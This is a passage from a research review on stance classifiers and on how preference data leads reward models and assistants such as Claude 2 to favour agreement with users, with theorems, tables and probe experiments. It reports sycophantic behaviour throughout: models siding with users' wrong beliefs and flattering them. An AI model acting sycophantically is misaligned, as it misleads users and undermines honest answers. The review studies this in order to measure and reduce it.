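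The two UKP test topics are also among the easier ones. Schiller and colleagues did not report scores on the harder topics, so their experiment does not show whether training on 120 topics would stop a classifier from labeling arguments for abortion as arguments against it.

In another experiment in the same paper, Schiller and colleagues gradually enlarged the training set, always drawing equally from all 120 topics. With only 16 sentences per topic, or 1,920 in total, ERNIE 2.0 scored 0.6290 on the new corpus. The classifier trained on five UKP topics had scored 0.6292 on the same test with nine times as many sentences. Part of this result again comes from training and testing on the same corpus, but the 1,920 sentences cost only about $290, against $3,266 for the whole new corpus. Adding more sentences on the same topics helped much less. The score peaked at 0.6617 with 12,000 sentences,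 a gain of 3.3 points for six times the data.

### Changing only the number of topics

The two corpora differed in more than their number of topics, so Schiller and colleagues also varied the number of topics within single corpora. They used their own corpus and two collections of Wikipedia sentences, the IAM and IBM corpora. In each, they fixed the training set at 960, 1,440, 2,880 or 5,760 sentences, raised the number of topics in steps of five, and fitted a trend line to the scores.

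| Corpus | What the classifier labels | Are the test topics new? | Largest gain along the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150-topic corpus | For, against or no argument | Yes | 1.1 points, with 960 sentences |
| IAM | For, against or no relation | No | 1.6 points, with 960 sentences |
| IBM | Evidence or no evidence | Yes | 1.9 points, with 1,440 sentences |

Only the 150-topic corpus tests stance on unseen topics, and it shows the smallest gain. In the IAM corpus, the training and test topics overlap, so adding training topics can add some that are also in the test set. The IBM labels do not record which side a sentence takes.

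The gains shrank on the 150-topic and IAM corpora as the training set grew, but not on the IBM corpus. Schiller and colleagues suggest this is because a larger sample is already more varied. The design may also contribute. With 144 sentences per topic, a training set of 5,760 needs at least 40 topics, so the largest sets were never tested with few topics. The gain of 2.6 points between five and 120 topics suggests that variety can still matter in a large training set if it starts with very few topics.

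Schiller and colleagues recommend up to 160 topics, with at most 100 sentences on each. The evidence for going beyond 120 comes from the IBM corpus, the only one with more than 120 training topics, and its task does not involve stance. They leave open whether the benefit of adding topics levels off, or even reverses, above the 166 available in that corpus.

The effect is probably real, because the trend is upward on all three corpora and at every size. It is small partly because there isn't much to gain. When Jakobsen and colleagues added the tested topic to the training set, the average score rose by only 2.3 points, and training on other topics is unlikely to do much better.

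The earlier formula for stance, s = v · k, suggests another reason. More topics should help a classifier recognize praise and criticism, which determine v. But it does not learn the k for gun control and high-capacity magazines from examples about fracking and whaling.

### Choosing a varied subset

Variety can also come from selecting examples from existing data. In *Topic-Guided Sampling For Data-Efficient Multi-Domain Stance Detection*, Arakelyan, Arora and Augenstein (2023) combined 16 stance datasets and trained RoBERTa-large on less than 10% of the sentences. To select them, they first used a topic model to group the texts by subject. From each group, they repeatedly picked the text least similar to a running average, which they updated after every pick. Training used an extra loss term that pulls texts with the same stance label together and pushes the others apart.

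To test transfer, they left one dataset out of training at a time. Their system averaged a macro F1 of 0.594 on the omitted datasets, compared with 0.492 for the previous best system, which used all the training data. When they replaced their selection with a stratified random sample of the same size, the score fell 9 points to 0.504. The same replacement lowered the score by only 5 points on datasets that were part of training, so careful selection helped more on unfamiliar data.

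A gain of 9 points is much larger than anything Schiller and colleagues found, but it could also have causes other than topic variety. The method also evens out the number of examples per topic and the mix of labels within each topic. Across the 20 most common topics, the standard deviation in the number of examples fell from 4,094 to 64. Keeping a tenth of the data without balancing it would have left that figure at about 410. Within topics, the standard deviation in label counts fell from 591 to 12. A classifier trained on the original data can learn that texts about a certain politician are usually hostile. Balancing the labels removes that shortcut even if the number of topics stays the same.

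Leaving a dataset out of training does not guarantee that its topics are new either. Abortion, for example, appears in both the UKP corpus and a collection of tweets in the same benchmark. The results for single datasets are also erratic. On the UKP sentences, the system of Arakelyan and colleagues scored higher with the corpus left out of training (0.721) than with it included (0.628), the opposite of what one would expect.

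### Thousands of claims from three sources

*A Benchmark for Cross-Domain Argumentative Stance Classification on Social Media* (Yuan, Xi and Singh, 2025) covers many more topics, with 30,961 arguments on 4,498 claims in 21 domains. Its topics are full claims rather than noun phrases, which is closer to how users state their positions. Using claims also changes some of the labels. For example, an argument that nuclear weapons deter enemies supports "nuclear weapons" but opposes the claim that all countries should give them up.

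The arguments come from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, from two debate websites, and from GPT-3, an older language model, which wrote arguments for both sides. No test claim appears in the training data. The table shows macro F1 for LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, after training on each source.

| Training source | Tested on Reddit | Tested on debate sites | Tested on GPT-3 arguments |
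|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.820 | 0.513 | 0.652 |
| Debate sites | 0.665 | 0.672 | 0.822 |
| GPT-3 arguments | 0.515 | 0.453 | 0.759 |
| All three | 0.851 | 0.733 | 0.834 |

The model trained on Reddit did well on new claims from Reddit, but on the debate sites it scored 16 points below the model trained on those sites. The way the Reddit data was built may explain much of this gap. Every argument for a claim is the opening post of a discussion, and every argument against it is a reply that changed the poster's mind. A classifier can therefore score well on Reddit by telling posts from replies, but this shortcut fails everywhere else. Adding more Reddit topics does not remove the shortcut, because it works on all of them.

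Yuan and colleagues never varied the number of claims on its own, and comparing their data sources doesn't show a simple advantage for having more claims. The debate sites supplied the fewest training claims, 392 against 748 from Reddit, but about four times as many arguments per claim. LLaMA-7B and BERT averaged better over the three test sets when trained on the debate sites than when trained on Reddit, while T5 did better with Reddit. Training on all three sources gave LLaMA-7B its best score on each test set, but this again increased the size and variety of the data together. With about a quarter of the combined data, each model reached nearly 95% of its best performance, much like the early flattening that Schiller and colleagues saw.

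### Recent work with language models

Research from 2025 and 2026 bears on the question less directly. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026) finds that, on a large Chinese social-media dataset, fine-tuned language models classify stance more consistently across contexts than prompted ones. Training on stance examples therefore still seems to help beyond what a language model learns in pretraining.

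The similarity of the training topics to the new topic may matter as well as their number. The review *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) reports that training on several targets together works better or worse depending on how related they are. Results from *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026), a competition on Arabic tweets, seem to conflict with this. Systems scored higher on electric cars and the trimester system, which are not close to any training topic, than on women driving, which is close to the training topic of women's empowerment. The organizers suggest that differences in polarization, label balance, dialect and sarcasm could be responsible. The related training topic may still have helped, but by less than the topics differ in difficulty, as with the UKP corpus. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), which trains a stance classifier to balance the evidence that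 a language model retrieves, leaves the problem of unseen topics unsolved.

### What carries over to reward models

The results apply most directly to a separate classifier that detects agreement so that a developer can penalize it. A developer building such a classifier would do better to label a few dozen sentences on each of a hundred topics than thousands on each of five, and to take the sentences from several sources.

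For reward models, the evidence concerns only how well they recognize agreement, and more topics may improve that less than they did for ERNIE 2.0. GPT-5.2 scored 0.773 on the UKP corpus without any UKP training examples, while ERNIE 2.0 scored 0.724 after training on 120 topics. The comparison is rough because the test sentences differ, but it suggests that a reward model built on a large language model starts with much of the knowledge that extra topics would supply.

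None of these experiments measured how much weight models give to agreement, and their labels differ from preference labels in a way that matters here. Whether a sentence opposes nuclear energy doesn't depend on who reads it, but a preference label records which answer a rater liked, and the rater may have liked it because it agreed with the user. Adding more debates tends to cancel out mistakes specific to one debate, but not a bias towards agreement that runs through all of them. More topics could even teach the reward model to apply that bias more widely.

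## How preference data can teach a reward model to favour agreement

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters favour agreement. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowd-workers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was better written and which agreed more with the user's beliefs. Each comparison became a number φ: +1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. A logistic regression then predicted the crowd-workers' choices:

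P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each weight α measures how much a feature affects the choice when the other features are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72% correctly, so the 23 features seem to capture much of what a reward model could learn from these choices.

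Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response was preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score lead of only 0.24.

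The regression gives agreement a single weight for all prompts, so it can't show whether the bias depends on topic.

Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic had trained partly on the HH-RLHF choices and used to train its assistant Claude 2. They used it for best-of-N selection, with N up to 32, on answers from an earlier assistant. The selected answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But selecting with the same reward model gave less sycophantic answers when the conversation opened with a request for truthfulness. During its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to repeat users' mistakes more often and to tailor its feedback more to what the user liked.

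In a further test, users stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a similar reward model, which gave it an advantage.

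All these users believed the misconception, so the test does not separate a preference for agreement from a preference for one side. In the notation of the crossed test, it measures 2(a + b). The hardest misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. The reward model may therefore have favoured some false answers because it misclassified them as true, and might have done the same for a sceptical user.

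### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically when raters' choices lead to a reward model that favours agreement. They take a single prompt x in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers y into those that agree, with A(x, y) = 1, and those that correct the user, with A(x, y) = 0. The mean reward gap is

Δ(x) = (average score of agreeing answers) − (average score of correcting answers)

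The averages weight each answer by how often the assistant gives it before preference training. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects, can create a gap between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues therefore summarise the raters' bias by the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair:

B(x) = average of ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer

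By their Theorem 4, Δ(x) and B(x) have the same sign if some set of scores reproduces the raters' probabilities exactly under the Bradley-Terry formula. The proof shows that they are equal. With unlimited data, the training loss is lowest when the reward model's probabilities match the raters'. The difference in score between any two answers then equals ln(P / (1 − P)) for that pair. Averaging this equation over mixed pairs gives B(x) on one side and Δ(x) on the other.

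Suppose a user believes that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. The assistant corrects the user in half of its answers and politely agrees in the other half. If raters prefer the polite agreement 60% of the time, then B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41, and the reward model learns to score agreement 0.41 higher than correction.

Now suppose that one in ten of the agreeing answers is gushing flattery, which raters prefer to the correction only 1% of the time (log-odds of about −4.60). Raters still choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the reward model now scores agreement lower on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however often raters prefer agreement, as long as the log-odds of the rare, disliked answers are negative enough. Counting how often agreeing answers win can therefore give the wrong sign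 for the average difference in reward.

Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Raters might prefer A to B and B to C but also C to A, for example, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Theorem 5 covers such cases. If all the probabilities for mixed pairs, both the raters' and the reward model's, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's miss the raters' by ε on average, then

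Δ(x) ≥ B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.1, a bias above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap if the average error is 2 percentage points, but the bias must exceed 0.56 if the average error is 5 points. Shapira and colleagues show that this allowance for error is necessary by constructing four answers for which B is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07.

### From a reward gap to a more agreeable assistant

Theorem 1 gives the condition under which training on the scores makes the assistant agree more. Under the ideal training formula described earlier, the change in the rate of agreement is

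Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(β·r) over the assistant's original answers. Agreement increases exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average e^(β·r) than corrections. In the first goldfish example, with β = 1, this quantity is 1.5 for agreement and 1 for correction. The covariance is 0.125 and Z is 1.25, so the rate of agreement rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%.

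When training is weak, the sign of the covariance between A and the score itself determines whether agreement rises or falls (Theorem 2). For a single prompt, that covariance has the same sign as the mean reward gap, so the gap links the raters' choices to the assistant's behaviour, but only for small β. In the second goldfish example the gap is −0.09, so very light training slightly reduces agreement. Once β exceeds about 0.1 the effect reverses, and at β = 1 the assistant agrees 57% of the time. This happens because stronger training can at most eliminate the gushing answers, while it keeps making the polite ones more common.

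For best-of-N, Theorem 3 gives the change in agreement as N·Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the assistant's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank, not on the gaps between their scores. In the second example, keeping the better of two answers raises agreement from 50% to 70%, and keeping the best of eight raises it to 99%. Every polite agreement in that example outranks every correction. Real effects are smaller because real answers also differ in clarity, detail and other qualities.

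Over a mixed set of prompts, Theorem 2 depends on the average of p(1 − p)Δ(x), where p is the original rate of agreement. A few topics can make that average positive if Δ(x) is large and positive on them and the assistant originally agreed about half the time. An assistant that becomes more sycophantic overall may therefore have been trained with a reward model that favours agreement on only some topics.

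### Why covering both sides does not help

Collecting prompts from users on both sides of every issue will not remove the bias if B(x) is positive on both sides, which Shapira and colleagues say can happen.

Suppose that half the prompts about nuclear energy come from supporters and half from opponents, and that raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in both halves. Pro-nuclear answers then win half of their comparisons, so favouring that side would not help the reward model fit the data. Agreeing answers still win 60%, and the reward model can fit this only by scoring them 0.41 higher than disagreeing ones. If all the prompts came from supporters, the agreeing answer would always be the pro-nuclear one, and the reward model could fit the data equally well by favouring pro-nuclear answers. Balanced prompts rule out that alternative, so they may make the reward model more likely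 to learn to reward agreement itself.

The theorems do not show whether a reward model that learns to favour agreement on one topic will also favour it on others. They treat each prompt separately and place no limits on the scores a reward model can give. They are therefore equally compatible with a gap of 0.41 on every topic and with a gap of 0.8 on nuclear energy and none on the minimum wage. A real reward model has limited data and uses one network for all prompts. If raters favour agreement on one topic but not on another, the model may learn the difference, or it may learn a single bonus of intermediate size and favour agreement on both. Shapira and colleagues write that reward learning "can internalize" a general rule that agreement is good, which is plausible but does not follow from the theorems.

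Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may like an answer that supports the user or saves the user embarrassment, even if they think the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's belief and choose the answer that matches it. The second reason should have most effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the rater then always shares the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such data produce more sycophantic reward models than data from independent raters, but they did not test this.

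If the conjecture is right, using independent raters would reduce the agreement preference but could introduce a side preference. Suppose raters choose the answer that matches their own view 70% of the time. If they rate answers to their own prompts, answers that agree with the user win 70% of comparisons on both sides of the debate. If independent raters judge the answers instead, and 80% of them support nuclear energy, pro-nuclear answers win 62% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), whatever the user's position. A reward model trained on such comparisons would not learn to prefer agreement, but it would learn a side preference on every topic where the raters lean one way.

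### Preference data from three sources

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much raters favour agreement in HH-RLHF and two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a website compare answers from two models and vote. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. A language model graded the answers from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses what the user said). The study includes only conversations in which the user made a claim. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

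| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | More agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak, and the many ties support that description. But when the two answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena differed in agreeability, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the goldfish example. Even a weak preference in the data could have a large effect on the assistant. If a reward model reproduced this one as a uniform lead of 0.36, training with β = 5 would raise the assistant's rate of agreement from 50% to 86%.

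The 59% figure does not measure bias, though, because it does not hold other qualities equal, as the regression by Sharma and colleagues does. An agreeable answer may win because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore divided the claims by validity and by subject matter, treating a claim as contested if it has substantial evidence or expert opinion on both sides. The table gives the gap in percentage points for some of these groups.

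| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

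They conclude that the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the case that human feedback teaches models to flatter. HH-RLHF fits this conclusion fairly well, with a gap of 15.1 points for valid claims about the user's own actions and 3.4 for invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena fits it badly, because its largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, the preference is often against agreement where agreement is doubtful, with a gap of −7.7 points for unsupported claims that users make about themselves.

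The contested claims are the closest to the political topics discussed so far. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters favoured agreement on all three kinds of contested claim. They favoured it on moral claims at least as much as on valid factual claims. Raters would produce this pattern if they like to see a user's opinion confirmed. But the study did not compare users on opposite sides of an issue, so raters who mostly shared the users' opinions could also have produced it.

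The datasets also differ in how the preference changes with the stakes. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to what each project asked of its raters. Chatbot Arena voters pick whichever answer they like, and HH-RLHF workers were asked to choose as if they had written the request themselves. Both put the rater in the user's position, so the larger gaps in these two datasets are consistent with the conjecture about raters who write their own prompts, but they don't test it, because the datasets also contain different claims and answers.

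These results are consistent with the earlier study. Both find that HH-RLHF raters somewhat favour agreement, and Sharma and colleagues had already reported that the raters also favour truthfulness. The newer work mainly changes the interpretation, by showing that part of the preference for agreement may be justified and that its strength depends on the claim and the dataset.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any reward models on this uneven data, so they could not check whether a model would keep the differences between kinds of claim or average over them. They note that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a broader link between agreement and reward. In public reward models, Shapira and colleagues found a positive reward gap favouring agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a false belief, which suggests that these models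 do not reward agreement everywhere.

### Agreement before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, asked how much of an assistant's sycophancy comes from preference training. They tested three small assistants, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Each begins as a base model that predicts text, which developers fine-tune first on example answers to instructions and then on preference data. Three tests measured whether the assistant abandons correct answers under pressure, shares the user's opinions, and flatters users who ask for advice.

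In all nine combinations of model and test, the fine-tuned model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

In the opinion test, the most relevant one here, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the assistant supports on a question in philosophy, politics or language-processing research. An assistant that ignored the user's beliefs would agree about 50% of the time.

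| Assistant | Base model | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three base models already leaned towards agreeing with the user. Preference training made no difference to SmolLM3 and little to OLMo 3, whose largest increase came later, during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. In Tülu 3, preference training accounted for 7.2 of the 21.4 points by which agreement rose. Tülu 3's score before preference training was 92% of its score afterwards, but this ratio understates the effect of preference training because it counts the first 50 points as sycophancy. If only agreement above 50% is counted, the ratio is about 83%.

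Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers disagreeing. They then scored examples from each training stage by how far they lie along this direction. On average, preference data scored about the same as fine-tuning data for SmolLM3, higher for OLMo 3 and lower for Tülu 3. Fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and it included the four highest-scoring datasets for every model. Yang and colleagues infer that exposure to sycophancy is probably greatest during fine-tuning.

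The average matters less for preference training, though, because only the difference between chosen and rejected answers affects the loss. Yang and colleagues report that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones in all three families. The preference data therefore favour whatever this direction measures, as expected from the earlier account.

The assistants' behaviour is also a poor guide to what a reward model would learn from the same data. These developers fine-tuned the assistants directly on preference pairs, so Yang and colleagues had no separate reward model to test. SmolLM3 also already agreed so often that, with β = 1, a lead of 0.41 would have raised its agreement rate by at most 2.6 points.

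The study therefore contradicts the common claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least for three small models, but it is consistent with preference data teaching a reward model to favour agreement. Sharma and colleagues had observed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Some of the sycophancy in the fine-tuning stage may come indirectly from preferences, because larger assistants that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence.

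Most of Tülu 3's increase in agreement during preference training came from philosophy questions, on which fine-tuning had barely changed the rate of agreement. The preference data may have rewarded agreement more strongly in philosophy than in politics. But the same bonus for agreement on every subject could also have produced this result if the assistant was still about as likely to disagree as to agree with users about philosophy, and already agreed with nearly all of them about politics.

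## How far the preference for agreement carries over between subjects

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity in the Tülu 3 result by using a reward model to score prepared answers, since an assistant's initial habits then don't affect the scores. They have done this mainly with factual questions, where the user believes a wrong answer and the reward model scores responses that accept or correct the error.

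### How often agreement outscores correction

Shapira and colleagues took their prompts from SycophancyEval, a test collection by Sharma and colleagues. Its sources include TriviaQA (general-knowledge quiz questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and AQuA (algebra problems). In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". In others, the user responds to the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

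For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, instructing the language model to endorse the user's error in 64 and correct it in the other 64. They scored the answers with public reward models and compared the two averages to estimate the mean reward gap Δ(x) directly. The share of prompts with a positive gap, the 30–40% mentioned earlier, was similar across the source datasets and across reward models of different designs. It was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?"

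Reward models may value agreement differently between subjects even if agreement outscores correction on a similar share of prompts in each. In the crossed test, the gain from agreeing with user u is 2(a + b·u). If the correct answer counts as the for-side, b is the preference for the truth and a mistaken user has u = −1, so the gain is 2(a − b) and agreement outscores correction wherever a exceeds b. If a is 0.3 on every prompt and b is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens on about 34% of prompts. The share is the same if a is zero everywhere and b has a mean of 0.2 and the same standard deviation. In that second case, the user's position has no effect on the scores, and the reward model prefers the wrong answer on about a third of prompts.

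The small increase under "Are you sure?" is some evidence that pressure from the user matters, although the prompts also differ in other ways. A direct test would be to score the same answers after a neutral version of each question and measure how much the gap changes.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of best-of-N selection. They used one language model's answers to sort the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, then drew new answers from a different model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's error more often on the positive-gap prompts and less often on the negative-gap prompts. The direction of the gap therefore does not depend on one particular set of answers. The same reward model can make an assistant more sycophantic on some questions and less sycophantic on others.

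They also found that an assistant was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, even though most prompts had a negative gap. This is possible because the effect of each gap also depends on how undecided the assistant was, as the earlier theory shows. Other changes during training may have contributed.

### Five reward models and four sets of questions

*One Bias After Another* uses a stricter test that counts only questions a reward model answers correctly when the user suggests no answer. For each multiple-choice question, the reward model scores every option as the assistant's answer, and the highest-scoring option counts as its choice. The researchers then add "I think the answer is …" to the user's message and score the options again. Because the reward model ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion, ignorance alone cannot explain a switch to the user's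 wrong answer.

Three of the five reward models tested belong to the recent Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which uses one training procedure with different base models. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the DeBERTa model is an older and weaker one from the OpenAssistant project. Both results columns in the table cover questions that the reward model had answered correctly, and the last column is calculated from those two.

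| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 62% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 64% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 79% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 60% |

A reward model that ignored the user would keep all its correct answers. It would side with wrong users 0% of the time and with right users 100% of the time, for an average of 50%. As in the crossed test, averaging over the two kinds of user largely cancels the preference for the correct answer, so the excess over 50% is a rough measure of how far the suggestion pulls the model's choice. (It is only rough because a model may also switch to an option that nobody suggested.)

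Four of the five models score similarly on this measure, and AllenAI-Llama-8B is the exception. DeBERTa has the highest rate of wrongful agreement, but it agrees with users about equally often whether they are right or wrong. When the user endorses a correct answer, it still abandons that answer 40% of the time. Much of its apparent sycophancy is therefore instability, since almost any change to the prompt may change its choice. Instability does not explain the result for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which almost never abandons a correct answer that the user supports.

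The paper's appendix gives the rate of wrongful agreement for each dataset, again counting only questions that the reward model answered correctly. GSM8K-MC contains grade-school mathematics problems, and MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects. PlausibleQA pairs each factual question with its three most plausible wrong answers. The BigBench questions come from 18 varied tasks in a larger collection.

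| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 55.3% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% | 33.6% | 54.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 30.5% |

All five models favor agreement with users who are wrong on all four datasets, so the tendency is not confined to one kind of question. But the rates vary widely. Skywork-Llama-8B favors such agreement more than four times as often on mathematics problems as on PlausibleQA, so an auditor who tested only PlausibleQA would badly underestimate the problem.

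### Narrow leads or a larger bonus

The differences between datasets do not show that the reward models give agreement more weight in mathematics. A fixed bonus for agreement changes which answer a model prefers only when the correct answer leads by less than the bonus. The researchers removed questions the model had answered wrongly but kept those where the correct answer had narrowly won.

A constant bonus for agreement can overturn very different shares of correct answers, depending on how large their original leads are. Suppose that a suggestion always raises the user's answer by 1 relative to the correct answer, and that the correct answer's original lead follows an exponential distribution with mean μ. The suggestion then overturns a share 1 − e^(−1/μ) of the correct answers. With an average lead of 1.4, that share is 51%, the rate for Skywork-Llama-8B on GSM8K-MC. With an average lead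 of 8, it is just under 12%, the rate on PlausibleQA. The bonus and average leads are invented to fit these rates.

Another experiment in the paper offers a partial check. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and compared it with a wrong answer stated plainly. The user suggests no answer, so agreement isn't involved. Skywork-Llama-8B failed to prefer the hedged correct answer 73.5% of the time on GSM8K-MC, 57.0% on BigBench, 53.7% on MMLU and 33.2% on PlausibleQA. Ranked by failure rate, the four datasets are in the same order as for wrongful agreement.

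The orders also match for AllenAI-Llama-8B and for Skywork-Qwen-8B, whose weakest dataset is BigBench on both tests. They don't match for the two weaker models. At least for the three larger ones, users seem to overturn correct answers most easily on the datasets where those answers are least stable under any disturbance. The comparison is imperfect because the hedging test also includes questions the model had answered wrongly.

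Reward models may still give a larger bonus for agreement in mathematics. For each of the five models, the dataset where it most often agrees with a wrong suggestion is also the one where a correct suggestion most often leads it to get right a question it had got wrong. This could happen because the competing answers have close scores, so that even a small bonus changes the winner, or because the bonus is larger. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to report how much each suggestion changes the scores, as well as how often it changes the winner. They would also need to account for the possibility that a reward model's scores may be more spread out on some subjects than on others.

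If small differences in score are the main reason, the preference for agreement may have an especially large effect on policy disputes. Neither side of an argument about the minimum wage is known to be correct, so the two answers may start with similar scores, and even a small bonus for agreement would then determine which scores higher. The exception would be topics where the reward model already scores one side much higher. None of the four datasets tests this, because nearly all of their questions have a known answer.

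### Removing a direction for agreement

The same researchers also used a probe to look for a representation of agreement inside the reward models. The probe is a direction in the activations, like the one Yang and colleagues found in assistants. If one direction represented agreement on every subject, a developer could correct the bias on all of them by removing that direction.

To fit the probe, they paired a user's suggestion with an answer that accepts it and with one that gives a different option. They recorded the model's final internal state h for each answer. The probe p is the difference between the average state for agreeing answers and the average for disagreeing ones, scaled to length 1. They then removed this component from every new answer and scored what was left:

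h_new = h − (p·h)p

If the scoring layer is linear, with r = w·h + c, the removal lowers an answer's score by (w·p)(p·h). Let d be the distance between the two average states before scaling. On the examples used to fit the probe, agreeing answers originally score d(w·p) higher on average, and the removal eliminates exactly this difference. That doesn't establish whether the removal also stops the reward model from favouring answers that agree with users who are wrong, or whether it leaves the model's other judgements intact.

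The correction reduced wrongful agreement in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, but the average rate across all 20 only dropped from 44% to 38%. It had a much larger effect on helpful agreement, in which a correct suggestion leads the model to fix a wrong answer. That fell in 18 of the 20 combinations, and the average rate dropped from 51% to 27%.

The problem is clearest in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the model most influenced by users. Unlike in the earlier table, the right-user column covers only questions that the model had answered wrongly without a suggestion.

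| Dataset | Sides with a wrong user: before | After | Sides with a right user: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| PlausibleQA | 26.5% | 23.2% | 70.1% | 27.5% |
| BigBench | 55.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% | 19.6% |

Removing the direction for agreement seems to have damaged the model's ability to favour correct answers in mathematics. On GSM8K-MC, agreement with users who were wrong rose by 13 points, while agreement with users who were right fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. A more deferential model would have agreed more often in both cases. Instead, the model now tends to prefer the wrong answer whatever the user suggests, although the two rates come from different questions.

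This supports the researchers' own explanation that agreement is "co-linear with useful signals" inside the reward models, meaning that the two lie along the same direction. A plausible reason is that users are often right, so in much of the training data an answer that agrees with the user is also correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters' preference for agreement was often largest on valid claims. Such data does little to train a reward model to distinguish agreement from correctness.

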